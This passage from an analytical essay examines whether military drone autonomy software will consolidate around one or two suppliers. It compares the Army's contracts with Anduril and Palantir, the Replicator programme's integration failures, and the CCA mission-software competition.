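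Panter's concern is more convincing for software that connects a whole force. Two brigades with incompatible digital maps can't easily share targets, whereas two CCAs can run different mission programs and still be useful. Each extra user makes a shared program more useful to the others, so the military has good reason to choose one supplier for everyone. v₂ is therefore small, because even an excellent rival program is worth little to a unit if nobody else uses it, and k is large, because everyone has to switch together.

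The US Army's large software contracts fit this pattern. In July 2025 Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the Army's command-and-control software. The next month the Army signed an agreement with Palantir, the company behind Maven, worth up to $10 billion over as many as ten years. *Shield AI's Hivemind Wins the CCA Software Layer*, a thinly sourced Robotics Press page, lists a Lattice contract with a $20 billion ceiling and a first order of $87 million.

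A ceiling limits what the Army may spend but does not oblige it to spend anything. If the figures for Lattice are right, the first order was less than 0.5% of the maximum. Such agreements can save money through bulk discounts, but they make it easier to order again from the same company than to hold a new competition, which adds to k. Palantir, a very profitable company whose business is mainly software, is the best evidence that a supplier can capture a lot of value without building airframes.

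Replicator shows the risk of buying drones before the software. The programme chose ready-built models, many of which had trouble connecting to existing command systems. It also failed to obtain software that could command large swarms of different drones, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*. Its problems went beyond software, since some systems turned out to be unfinished or purely conceptual, and others were too expensive and slow to build.

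Replicator partly supports Panter's doubt that the military can efficiently integrate dozens of control systems, even with open standards. If it can't, the Pentagon will probably settle on one or two suppliers, and he expects the whole industry to end up with six or seven large contractors. Advocates of open architecture can reply that the interface must come before the drones, as it did with the CCA. But the CCA is an easier case because it involves two similar jets that new contracts required to fit one standard, whereas Replicator had to integrate many kinds of drone that companies had already designed.

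The two programmes also differ in how much a software supplier could charge. Three firms have flown working mission software on the CCA, so the Air Force can make them compete on price. No firm supplied Replicator with a program that could command its mixed swarms, so the first to produce one could have charged a very high price until rivals caught up.

The Pentagon office that absorbed Replicator is now trying to buy software that it can load onto any cheap drone, and the military has chosen Shield AI to put Hivemind on the LUCAS attack drone. Here too, one company supplies the airframe and another the autonomy software. LUCAS is much closer than the CCA to the cheap weapons Panter has in mind. The Pentagon could test his prediction more fairly if, after a few years of Hivemind, it invited a second firm to fit its own software to the same drones and published what the change cost.
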